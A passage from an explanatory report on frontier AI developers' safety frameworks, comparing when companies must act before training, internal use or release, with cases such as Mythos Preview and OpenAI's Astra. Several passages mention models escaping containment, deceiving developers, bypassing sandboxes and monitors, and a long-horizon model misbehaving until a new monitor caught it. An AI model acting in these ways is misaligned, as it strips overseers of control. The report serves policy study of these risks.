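# Deployment-focused and training-focused safety commitments at frontier AI developers

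## The stages from training to release, and what a safety framework is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about them. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023) addressed the risk of a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most frameworks concentrate on help with biological weapons, on cyberattacks, and on the automation of AI research.

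A safety framework specifies when a developer must meet its duties, which may be before it trains a model, before its own staff use the model, or before it releases the model to customers.

### One model from pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example of the stages from training to release because the company documented all of them and then withheld the model from the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these stages. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and the tests the developer ran.

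Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Mythos Preview was pretrained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. At this stage, only the staff who run the training can access the model, and it can affect very little because the training software scores its predictions and nobody acts on them. But pretraining also produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who stole a copy of that file would have the model.

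Post-training comes next, and much of it today is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the training software rewards success. The same small group of staff has access, but the model now takes actions. The programs it writes run on real machines, and what they can reach depends on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the developer runs them. In 2026 some models in OpenAI's research clusters were not fully isolated and could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI stopped that work after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and also paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

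Testing takes place during and after training. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model can do unrestrained. Outsiders first get access at this stage. Several external groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview for cyber abilities, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop the model.

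On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of the model. The model had shown signs of very strong general abilities during training, and Anthropic worried that it could damage the internal systems it interacted with. For the first time, the company therefore held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely.

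This stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model for real work, whether or not the developer ever releases it. Far fewer people can use the model than after a public release, but it can have access to more systems. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, such models do engineering and AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models, and maintain core infrastructure. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could skew safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors. At OpenAI, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

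Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count a system as internally deployed only when the developer alone can use it. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition because a model can do sensitive work inside the company while customers use it too. The broader definition fits Mythos Preview better. The stages also overlap. Anthropic's staff were already using the model widely late in its development, so "before internal deployment" and "before the end of training" were different dates.

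External deployment, or release, came six weeks after the February opening. The term covers any way of making a model available to people outside the developer, either as a service, where customers send requests to the developer's computers, or as weights that anyone may download. Anthropic limited the service to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. It did so because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and a general release would have made that ability available to attackers too. Anthropic says in a footnote that its safety framework did not require the restriction.

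OpenAI divides the same path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how its protections change between stages. During research, nobody can yet rely on the model's alignment, so the company depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Once staff or customers can use the model, the company relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

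### Possessing a model and releasing it

A customer who uses a model as a service never receives the weights, and the developer can monitor the requests, block some of them and close the account. None of these controls apply to someone who holds the weights. According to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on safety commitments, such a person may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so someone who stole the weights could remove even refusals that no prompt could defeat. A developer that publishes the weights for download deliberately gives others the same control over the model, and cannot recall the copies.

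Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished "deployment risks" from "containment risks". Deployment risks come from active use of a model, by customers or by the company's own staff, while containment risks come from "merely possessing a powerful AI model". Anthropic's examples of containment risks were a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping during internal use. A model can therefore be dangerous even if no customer ever uses it, and safeguards on the public service don't reduce that danger.

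### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Frameworks mostly base their requirements on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model of a given ability, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access and isolation. A framework links the two with a rule of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place", and the developer will delay if Y is not ready. In a short example from the Carnegie Endowment, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

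Nobody can test directly whether a model has crossed such a threshold, because the decisive experiment would have novices build and release a weapon. Testers instead set easier tasks, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that does badly on them is still far from the threshold. Some developers add a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model comes near the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The first marks a dangerous ability. Once a model crosses it, the developer judges the model against the second, which sets how much risk may remain, with safeguards in place, if the developer is to deploy the model or train it further.

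The "then" half of the commitment can fall at different moments, and most of the disagreement over frameworks is about which:

- A *release obligation* is a duty that the developer must meet before it deploys a model externally.
- A *security obligation* is a duty to protect weights and development systems from theft or tampering.
- A *training obligation* is a duty that the developer must meet before a training run starts or continues.

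One threshold can trigger any of these. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Before deploying a model that could increase the risk from biological weapons, a developer would need monitoring and restrictions that prevent anyone from using it for that purpose. Before even building the model, it would need security good enough to prevent any malicious actor from stealing the weights. A developer that already had such a model but lacked that security should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. The Carnegie Endowment's version of the commitment is stricter, since a developer that cannot keep the weights from terrorists should not even store the model.

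If the security measure in METR's example is a requirement for storage, training can continue while engineers improve security, but if it is a requirement for training, the run must stop until they finish. How much an obligation burdens a developer therefore depends on when it applies as much as on what it requires. The timing can depend on severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risk before deployment when a model reaches a "High" level of ability, and during development when it reaches a "Critical" level, whatever the company's plans for release.

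A developer may write a safety case to show that it has met such a duty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use and setting; readers are meant to assume the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. A safety case can inform a decision to start a training run as well as a decision to release.

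Developers can use effective compute as a rough gauge of how far a model has advanced since its last assessment, which helps them decide when to test again. Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better method gets the same result from half the computation, a run of the same size using that method counts double. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks mentions reassessing risk at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.

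Marginal risk is the risk a developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. By this measure, a dangerous model adds less risk once a competitor has released a similar one. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small additions, each acceptable alone, build up into a large risk. It also notes that a fixed standard, which doesn't depend on what others have released, could hold back a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. Anthropic chose a fixed standard in 2023. Its policy stated that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

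### How the frameworks arose

METR, then called ARC Evals, and the researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first to adopt it, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own proposal. The policy credited the scheme that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing. Both documents covered training as well as release, and Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what the containment measures in place could handle.

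METR hoped safety frameworks would appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry. The first group would get a halt if tests found dangerous abilities, and the second would get permission to continue until then. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

OpenAI published a first version of its own framework later in 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to produce a framework, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development; Amazon, Naver and xAI set them for deployment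 but not for development. These are counts of clauses, which may bind a company tightly or hardly at all. The policies also change quickly. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1.

Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Charnock and colleagues note that the law also requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries of those assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

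Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for a day before giving its staff access, and it restricted access when it released the model. It could also have stopped partway through training, when the first signs of unusual capability appeared, or not started the training run. At which of these stages should a developer be required to act?

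## What developers' frameworks require at each stage

In a December 2025 count of twelve policies, METR found that eight include a promise to stop training and nine include a promise to hold back a release. But the promises to stop training are limited. Of the eight developers, three would stop if they could not protect the model weights, and two would stop only at the highest level of danger in their policy. The other three leave most of the decision to their own judgement.

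METR also made judgement calls when sorting the clauses. It counted the chip maker NVIDIA among the eight because NVIDIA's policy refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It did not count Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, although Magic's policy required safeguards for the wide release of any model that triggered its danger tests. METR cited the same passage from Google DeepMind as evidence of both kinds of halt.

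### Training pauses that depend on security

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the simplest rule. For each capability threshold, its framework sets a level of deployment safeguards and a level of security. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security. The security levels run from no special measures at level 1 to protection against state-backed thieves at level 4. The deployment safeguards apply only to products G42 offers outside the company. A G42 model that could help a novice build a biological weapon could therefore stay in training without any safeguards against misuse, as long as its weights were secured to the required level.

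Anthropic's policy worked in a similar way until 2026, though the rule is harder to find. By version 2.2, effective May 2025, the company's original promise to pause training had become one step in an emergency procedure. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, consisted of a deployment standard, which covered misuse by customers, and a security standard, which covered theft of the weights by most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

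If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, the company first had to look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. One example for security was moving the weights to a dedicated, isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one, and if the problem was security, it had to delete the weights. It was also not allowed to train any other model of equal or greater ability, so it would compare each model in pretraining with the one it could not secure and pause the run if the new model matched its ability.

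Only inadequate security could trigger that pause. If a model lacked adequate safeguards against misuse, Anthropic could not release it but could continue training it. The clause was also written for cases where an earlier model had already crossed the threshold. If the first model to cross it was still in training, the policy only implied a pause, since more training would normally produce a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic could not protect. The duty to delete weights went further than a pause because it barred Anthropic from keeping a dangerous model it had already trained. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3 in 2026.

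Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, most recently version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, fall into two groups, one for misuse and one for the ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is unusually explicit about timing. When a model reaches a misuse level, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before deploying the model externally, but not before deploying it internally or developing it further. When a model reaches an AI research level, the company must also do this before "high-risk internal deployment", but not before further development. Version 3.0, from September 2025, referred to "large scale" internal deployments, so the test has changed from how widely staff use a model to how dangerous the use is.

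That leaves security as the only condition on further training, and Google DeepMind has so much discretion over how to meet it that it would rarely have to stop a training run. The framework recommends a level of security for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For the thresholds that concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, version 3.1 raised the recommendation from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the company may also proceed if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because other developers give similar models the same protection. At the highest threshold, where a model could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at about the same cost, the framework recommends level 4 and adds that the whole industry must adopt it.

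METR gives two reasons why a developer might need to halt training. Thieves could steal the weights of a dangerous model, and some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may be possible to detect and correct only during training. Pauses that depend on security mainly address theft. They also offer some protection against a deceptive model because, as Google DeepMind points out, the same security measures make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company. They don't protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company.

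### Halts at the highest threshold

OpenAI's current framework, version 2 of 15 April 2025, requires a halt to development only at the higher of two danger levels. A model at the "High" level makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, for example by enabling a novice to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have strong security while developing such a model and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. At that level OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

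A company can specify a standard much faster than it can meet one, but the framework's general duty to reduce a Critical risk during development still applies. Together, the two rules most naturally mean that development stops while OpenAI works out which protections it needs, and that any later development must have those protections in place.

The duties at the High level also vary with the type of danger:

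- For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI must have security during development and safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
- For cyberattacks, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. A model with this ability could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.
- For AI self-improvement, where a model is worth as much as a mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, it must have security and nothing else.

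Self-improvement, the AI ability that matters most inside OpenAI, triggers no duty on internal use until it reaches Critical. One sign of Critical self-improvement is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If the company relied on the second sign, it could train several new models before it had to stop.

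OpenAI's thresholds have changed little since its first framework. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Version 2 dropped the low and medium grades because they had not affected the company's decisions.

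It is unclear how firmly these requirements bind OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether safeguards are sufficient and aims for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject its advice, under the oversight of a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the framework mostly leaves open how much assurance a safeguard must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is strongest for the Critical level, for which OpenAI had not yet written a standard. The company said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

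Meta also set separate rules for release and development based on the severity of the risk. Under version 1.1 of its framework, from 2025, Meta would not release a "high" risk model, meaning one that brought an attacker significantly closer to a catastrophe without making one possible. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Even the decision to stop development thus depended on how Meta planned to deploy the model. After pausing, Meta would look for other obstacles that might still prevent the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to its framework and reassess the model, which might then fall below the critical level. A model that only matched what attackers could already get elsewhere might not count as critical either, because of the word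 "uniquely".

Meta replaced this policy on 8 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the chemical, biological and cyber risks in the earlier policy. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous.

### Halts at the company's discretion

Microsoft has the broadest clause of the twelve. If it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its methods improve. The pause is not limited to the highest threshold or to security failures, so a lack of safeguards against misuse could in principle stop a training run. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and it could argue that a model in training poses no misuse risk that needs mitigating yet because no customer can use it. Its framework calls for safeguards that keep a model's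 risk at "medium", and its examples, such as refusals, abuse monitoring and gradual release to trusted users, mostly apply to models in use.

Magic's policy contains a different kind of training obligation, which applies when tests are missing. If a Magic model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, and the company had not yet built adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it would halt development until it had them. Anyone could check whether Magic had met this condition, because it depends on a benchmark score and whether the tests exist. The policy is looser about what happens once a risk passes a "red line", when the company will take measures that include pausing development "in the worst case".

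NVIDIA names no ability, score or failure that would lead it to pause. But it limits access to the weights to essential staff when a model shows frontier abilities before deployment, so its security obligation is more definite than its training obligation.

### Policies that stop only a release

Amazon, one of the three companies that set conditions only for halting deployment, promises not to deploy a model that crosses one of its thresholds until it has safeguards that adequately reduce the risk. It also tests models during training. If the results are bad, it must add safety and security measures, but it doesn't have to stop training while it does so. Naver, a South Korean internet company, will deploy a system only if its safeguards have proved effective. METR found measures to secure model weights in all twelve policies except Naver's.

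xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. An outsider with access to the tests could check both limits, but neither restricts training. xAI has since revised the policy at least twice. It wrote one version, xAI (2025), to comply with California's law, and dated it 31 December. Another, xAI (2026), followed on 30 June.

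Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has no clause in its framework for halting deployment or development, according to METR. The framework focuses on insecure code, discrimination and other everyday harms, and relies on filters, human review and ordinary corporate security.

The table below lists the conditions in all twelve policies. Undated entries use the wording METR recorded in December 2025.

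| Framework | What the developer needs before release | What stops training or further development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | ASL-3 deployment standard, or interim measures that are as good | Missing ASL-3 security |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Misuse safeguards at High, for biological, chemical and cyber abilities | Critical ability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
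| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Acceptable remaining risk; for AI research abilities, also before high-risk internal use | Security that the company judges inadequate |
| G42 | Deployment safeguards at the level set for the threshold | Missing security |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025, since replaced) | Risk reduced to "moderate" | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate |
| Microsoft | Risk no higher than "medium" after safeguards | Any risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate |
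| Magic | Safeguards before wide release, if danger tests trigger | Missing danger tests above a set coding score; uncontained danger "in the worst case" |
| NVIDIA | No halt condition | "When necessary" |
| Amazon | Safeguards that adequately reduce the risk | Nothing |
| Naver | Safeguards that have proved effective | Nothing |
| xAI (August 2025, since revised) | Scores within set limits on two tests | Nothing |
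| Cohere | No halt condition | Nothing |

### The Seoul promise and later rules

Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. By METR's count in December 2025, none of the four had included the commitment not to develop such a model in its own framework.

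The Seoul text can be read narrowly. Its commitment to halt applies only when mitigation fails, and a company may reason that it can always mitigate the risks of an unreleased model by not releasing it. Meta says it wrote version 1.1 of its framework "in line with" the commitments, and that version reserved a halt on development for critical risks that Meta could not mitigate. Companies whose frameworks left out development altogether would have to argue that withholding a model and guarding its weights is always sufficient mitigation.

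Later rules differ in which stages they cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, covers every stage. Signatories may proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it secures unreleased weights. These requirements follow the older pattern of covering release and security, but add internal use.

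OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. Most of it concerns deployment. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight. If too much risk remains after safeguards, OpenAI will not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". This implies that unacceptable risk could also hold up development, but the framework explicitly rules out only deployment.

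### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a model partway through training becomes able to find and exploit flaws in well-defended software by itself. Its developer has not yet built safeguards to stop customers from misusing this ability, and a capable criminal group could break into the network where the weights are stored. Developers' frameworks differ on what the developer must do next.

G42's framework sets thresholds for two dangers, one of which is cyberattack. Once a model reaches the cyberattack threshold, G42 must pause further development until its security is good enough and restrict deployment until the misuse safeguards are ready.

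Amazon's framework also includes a cyber threshold. If a model reaches it, Amazon cannot release the model and must start putting safety and security measures in place. Training can continue in the meantime, even though each further day of it may make the model more valuable to a thief.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets requirements according to a model's capability level. A model that can automate whole cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened" targets is at the High level, which requires strong security during development, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and safeguards against misuse before release. Continuing development without that security would break the first requirement, but the framework does not require OpenAI to stop the training run. OpenAI must halt development if a model reaches the Critical level, which means it can find and exploit previously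 unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

Anthropic's version 2.2 is the least definite of the four frameworks in this case. It lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate but sets no threshold at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. If Anthropic decided the model needed ASL-3 protection anyway, it would first try interim security, such as an isolated network. If that failed, it would have to delete the weights and not train any model as capable until its security met the standard. If Anthropic decided the model did not need ASL-3 protection, the policy would require nothing new.

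Under these frameworks, whether a model may continue training almost never depends on safeguards against misuse. Suppose a developer fixes its security but still has no misuse safeguards. G42 could resume training, and so could Anthropic if it had stopped. Amazon would never have stopped. OpenAI could continue training a High model, but it could not continue training a Critical one until it had specified standards for both safeguards and security. If G42 instead finished its misuse safeguards before fixing its security, its training would remain paused.

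### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical clause to a real model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra, then still in development, had performed so strongly in tests that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

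This was narrower than the halt in version 2, because work that met the new requirements could continue. It could be consistent with the text in two ways. OpenAI may have regarded the new requirements as the Critical standard that it had to specify, in which case the duty to halt ended almost immediately. Or it may have held that the duty had not yet begun, because on 7 August it had not confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, only that it could not rule this out. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By then it considered the safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

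Training did stop for a while, but not only because of the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the incident. The company paused some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter requirements for the training environment, and restarted a large run on 28 August. These delays show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training and still release a model soon afterwards. They are weaker evidence that the clause works, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident.

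OpenAI was also late in updating the framework. It had expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. By late September, the company had gone beyond the position in version 2, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, whether or not the model has reached a Critical threshold.

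## The case for tying obligations to release and security

Most duties in developers' frameworks either take effect when a developer releases a model or concern protecting its weights. The main argument for this arrangement is that outsiders can't use a model to cause a catastrophe unless the developer releases it or someone steals the weights. A developer that makes release safe and theft very difficult has therefore closed off misuse by outsiders, however dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands. It doesn't matter for this purpose when during training the dangerous ability appeared, because nobody outside the company could use it then.

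Developers and their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, have each made parts of this argument. The Forum matches security measures to the risk that a dangerous model is stolen, and deployment measures to the risk that it is misused after release. Anthropic (2026) warns in its June 2026 proposal for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework*, that a model can be safe to deploy and still dangerous if someone can steal or secretly copy it. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the same month, asking that companies fit their risk assessments and safeguards to a model's "deployment context" (reproduced in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

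People who favor tying obligations to release and security can accept that a model becomes dangerous during training. They argue that the danger leads to harm only when someone can use the model, and that obligations do the most good at that point.

### The argument as a sum

The reasoning is easier to check as arithmetic. The expected harm from an event is the size of the harm multiplied by the probability that it happens. To find the expected harm from one model, add up the routes by which it could cause a catastrophe:

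*expected harm = the sum, over all routes, of (chance that the route opens) × (chance that it then leads to catastrophe) × (size of the catastrophe)*

All the numbers below are inventions for the sake of illustration. A catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm, whichever route leads to it.

| Route to harm | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open access without safeguards | 10% chance of catastrophic misuse × 1,000 | 100 |
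| Open access with safeguards that stop 95% of that misuse | 5% of 100 | 5 |
| Theft of the weights | 2% chance of theft × 50% chance of catastrophic misuse × 1,000 | 10 |
| The model itself causes the harm before release | 0.1% × 1,000 | 1 |

If the developer releases the model without safeguards, the total is 111 units. Safeguards on release cut the total to 16, and theft accounts for 10 of those. The developer should therefore work on security next, since halving the chance of theft would remove 5 units, as much as perfecting the release safeguards. Only 1 unit comes from the model acting by itself before release, and neither release safeguards nor protection against thieves would reduce it. On these numbers, a training obligation could reduce the total very little.

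A developer that never trains the model avoids all 16 units. But a developer that trains and keeps the model can still avoid the 5 units from misuse by not releasing it, and can reduce the 10 units from theft by guarding the weights better. A ban on training therefore deserves credit only for preventing the harm that would remain after these measures, and its supporters must weigh that benefit against whatever good the model would have done.

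Weak release safeguards would not change this conclusion. If they stopped only half the misuse, that route would contribute 50 units and the total would rise to 61, but the obvious remedy would be a stricter release rule. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the 0.1%, the number that supporters of training obligations dispute.

### What a training restriction would also stop

On this view, restricting training would deny defenders valuable abilities, because attackers and defenders use the same ones. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, used the model for defence. According to *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found exploitable flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with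 certain limits.

Training gave the two models much the same abilities, but they differed in who could use them and for what. A rule on release can treat them differently, whereas a rule against training any model with such abilities would have prevented both models and the discovery of those old flaws.

In a summary of its proposals, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper and easier to develop dangerous viruses. Once a model is trained, its developer can refuse requests about viruses while answering those about drugs, and can give a trusted laboratory access that it denies to everyone else. Stopping the training run would deny the model to everyone, including drug researchers and trusted laboratories.

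This argument is strongest if attackers will soon have similar models anyway, because defenders would then need to find the flaws first. If no developer had trained a model like Mythos, the old flaws would have stayed in the software, but fewer people could have found and exploited them. How much protective work a training restriction prevents therefore depends partly on what other developers do.

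### Waiting for evidence

No one can measure what a model can do until it exists. Before a training run begins, a regulator can review the developer's plans and the amount of computation intended, but cannot tell from these whether the finished model will help someone make a weapon. A rule that barred runs above a certain size would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more general argument for waiting. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic knew that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but it did not know how the risk would appear or how best to test for it. Laws written then could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important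 dangers. Amodei writes that Anthropic met this problem several times with its own safety framework. He argues that if a company fixes its safety requirements far in advance, it may spend nearly all its compliance effort on requirements that matter little, and then discover large risks that they do not cover.

For this reason Anthropic at first supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Amodei called for binding rules once he believed Mythos had made the risks undeniable.

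This experience counts against detailed rules written in advance for any stage, including release. It counts more against training obligations because a developer has less evidence at the start of a run than at the end. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. The dilemma supports acting early as much as it supports waiting.

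Safeguards also depend on the model, because engineers have to find out how it misbehaves before they can train it to behave better or build monitors that catch the misbehavior. No developer could comply with a law that required proof of these safeguards before training began. But a model takes shape gradually, and developers test versions of it during training, so the law could still impose duties partway through a run.

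### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued that releasing models makes later ones safer. In a practice it calls iterative deployment, the company releases gradually more capable systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next one.

The idea grew out of OpenAI's early products. In June 2020 the company began giving outside developers online access to its language models. About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that deployment had taught the company far more about misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most, so a company that had not released its models would have kept preparing for the wrong problems.

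In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected this practice to a view about how AI progresses. OpenAI had once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. That view called for great caution with each system, which is why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. The company now expected steady progress, in which people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one. In that case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

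Iterative deployment allows a developer to restrict access to some models. OpenAI wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable despite its benefits, the company might limit it to trusted users or confined settings. OpenAI also said it might release tools or technologies the AI had developed while keeping the AI itself private. These options let a developer keep learning from a dangerous model while few people have access to it.

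The best recent evidence for the practice comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring, it showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session.

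OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The company then restored limited access.

This case is good evidence that limited use reveals problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned what it needed from use by its own employees alone. The failures also happened before release, when, according to the access argument, there is almost no risk.

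Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, responded to the 2025 post by accusing OpenAI of rewriting its own history. He argued that the post makes the company inclined to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection concerns the burden of proof. Learning from use is a reason to release a model in small steps, but it does not settle how sure a developer must be that each step is safe before taking it.

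### The June 2026 executive order

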